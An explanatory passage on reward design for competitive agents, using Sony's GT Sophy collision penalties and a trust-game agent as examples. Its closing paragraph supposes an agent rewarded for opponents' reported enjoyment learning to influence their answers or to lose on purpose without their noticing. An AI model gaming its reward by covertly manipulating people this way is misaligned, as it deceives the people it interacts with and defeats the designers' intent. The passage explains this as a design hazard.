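Designers can consider an opponent's interests before the law bans a harmful design. In racing, an agent trained only to finish first could learn to push other cars off the road. Sony's developers wanted GT Sophy to respect the customs of the sport, so they penalized it for collisions. Their 2022 paper describes specific penalties for hitting the car ahead and for collisions that were the agent's fault.

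These penalties affect the agent's choices in the same way as any other part of its reward. Suppose that forcing past a rival gains 5 points and a collision loses 8. If the manoeuvre always causes a collision, the agent loses 3 points each time. If it causes one only half the time, the agent gains 1 point on average and will learn to take the risk. A penalty therefore discourages bad behaviour without ruling it out, and dangerous driving can still raise the agent's score if the penalty is too small. Too large a penalty could make the agent too cautious to overtake.

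Fault is also difficult to assign, because two drivers can reasonably disagree about who should have given way. The developers have to turn an informal custom into a rule a program can check, and the agent has no incentive to respect anything they leave out. For example, a collision penalty wouldn't discourage GT Sophy from repeatedly overtaking the same beginner without touching her car.

The reward could include other interests. The trust-game agent FAIR, for example, lost reward when the two players' earnings differed. But what a player wants is often harder to measure than a collision or a bank balance. If developers rewarded an agent for how much its opponents said they enjoyed a race, the agent would have an incentive to influence their answers. It might learn to drive more considerately, or to lose on purpose without their noticing.
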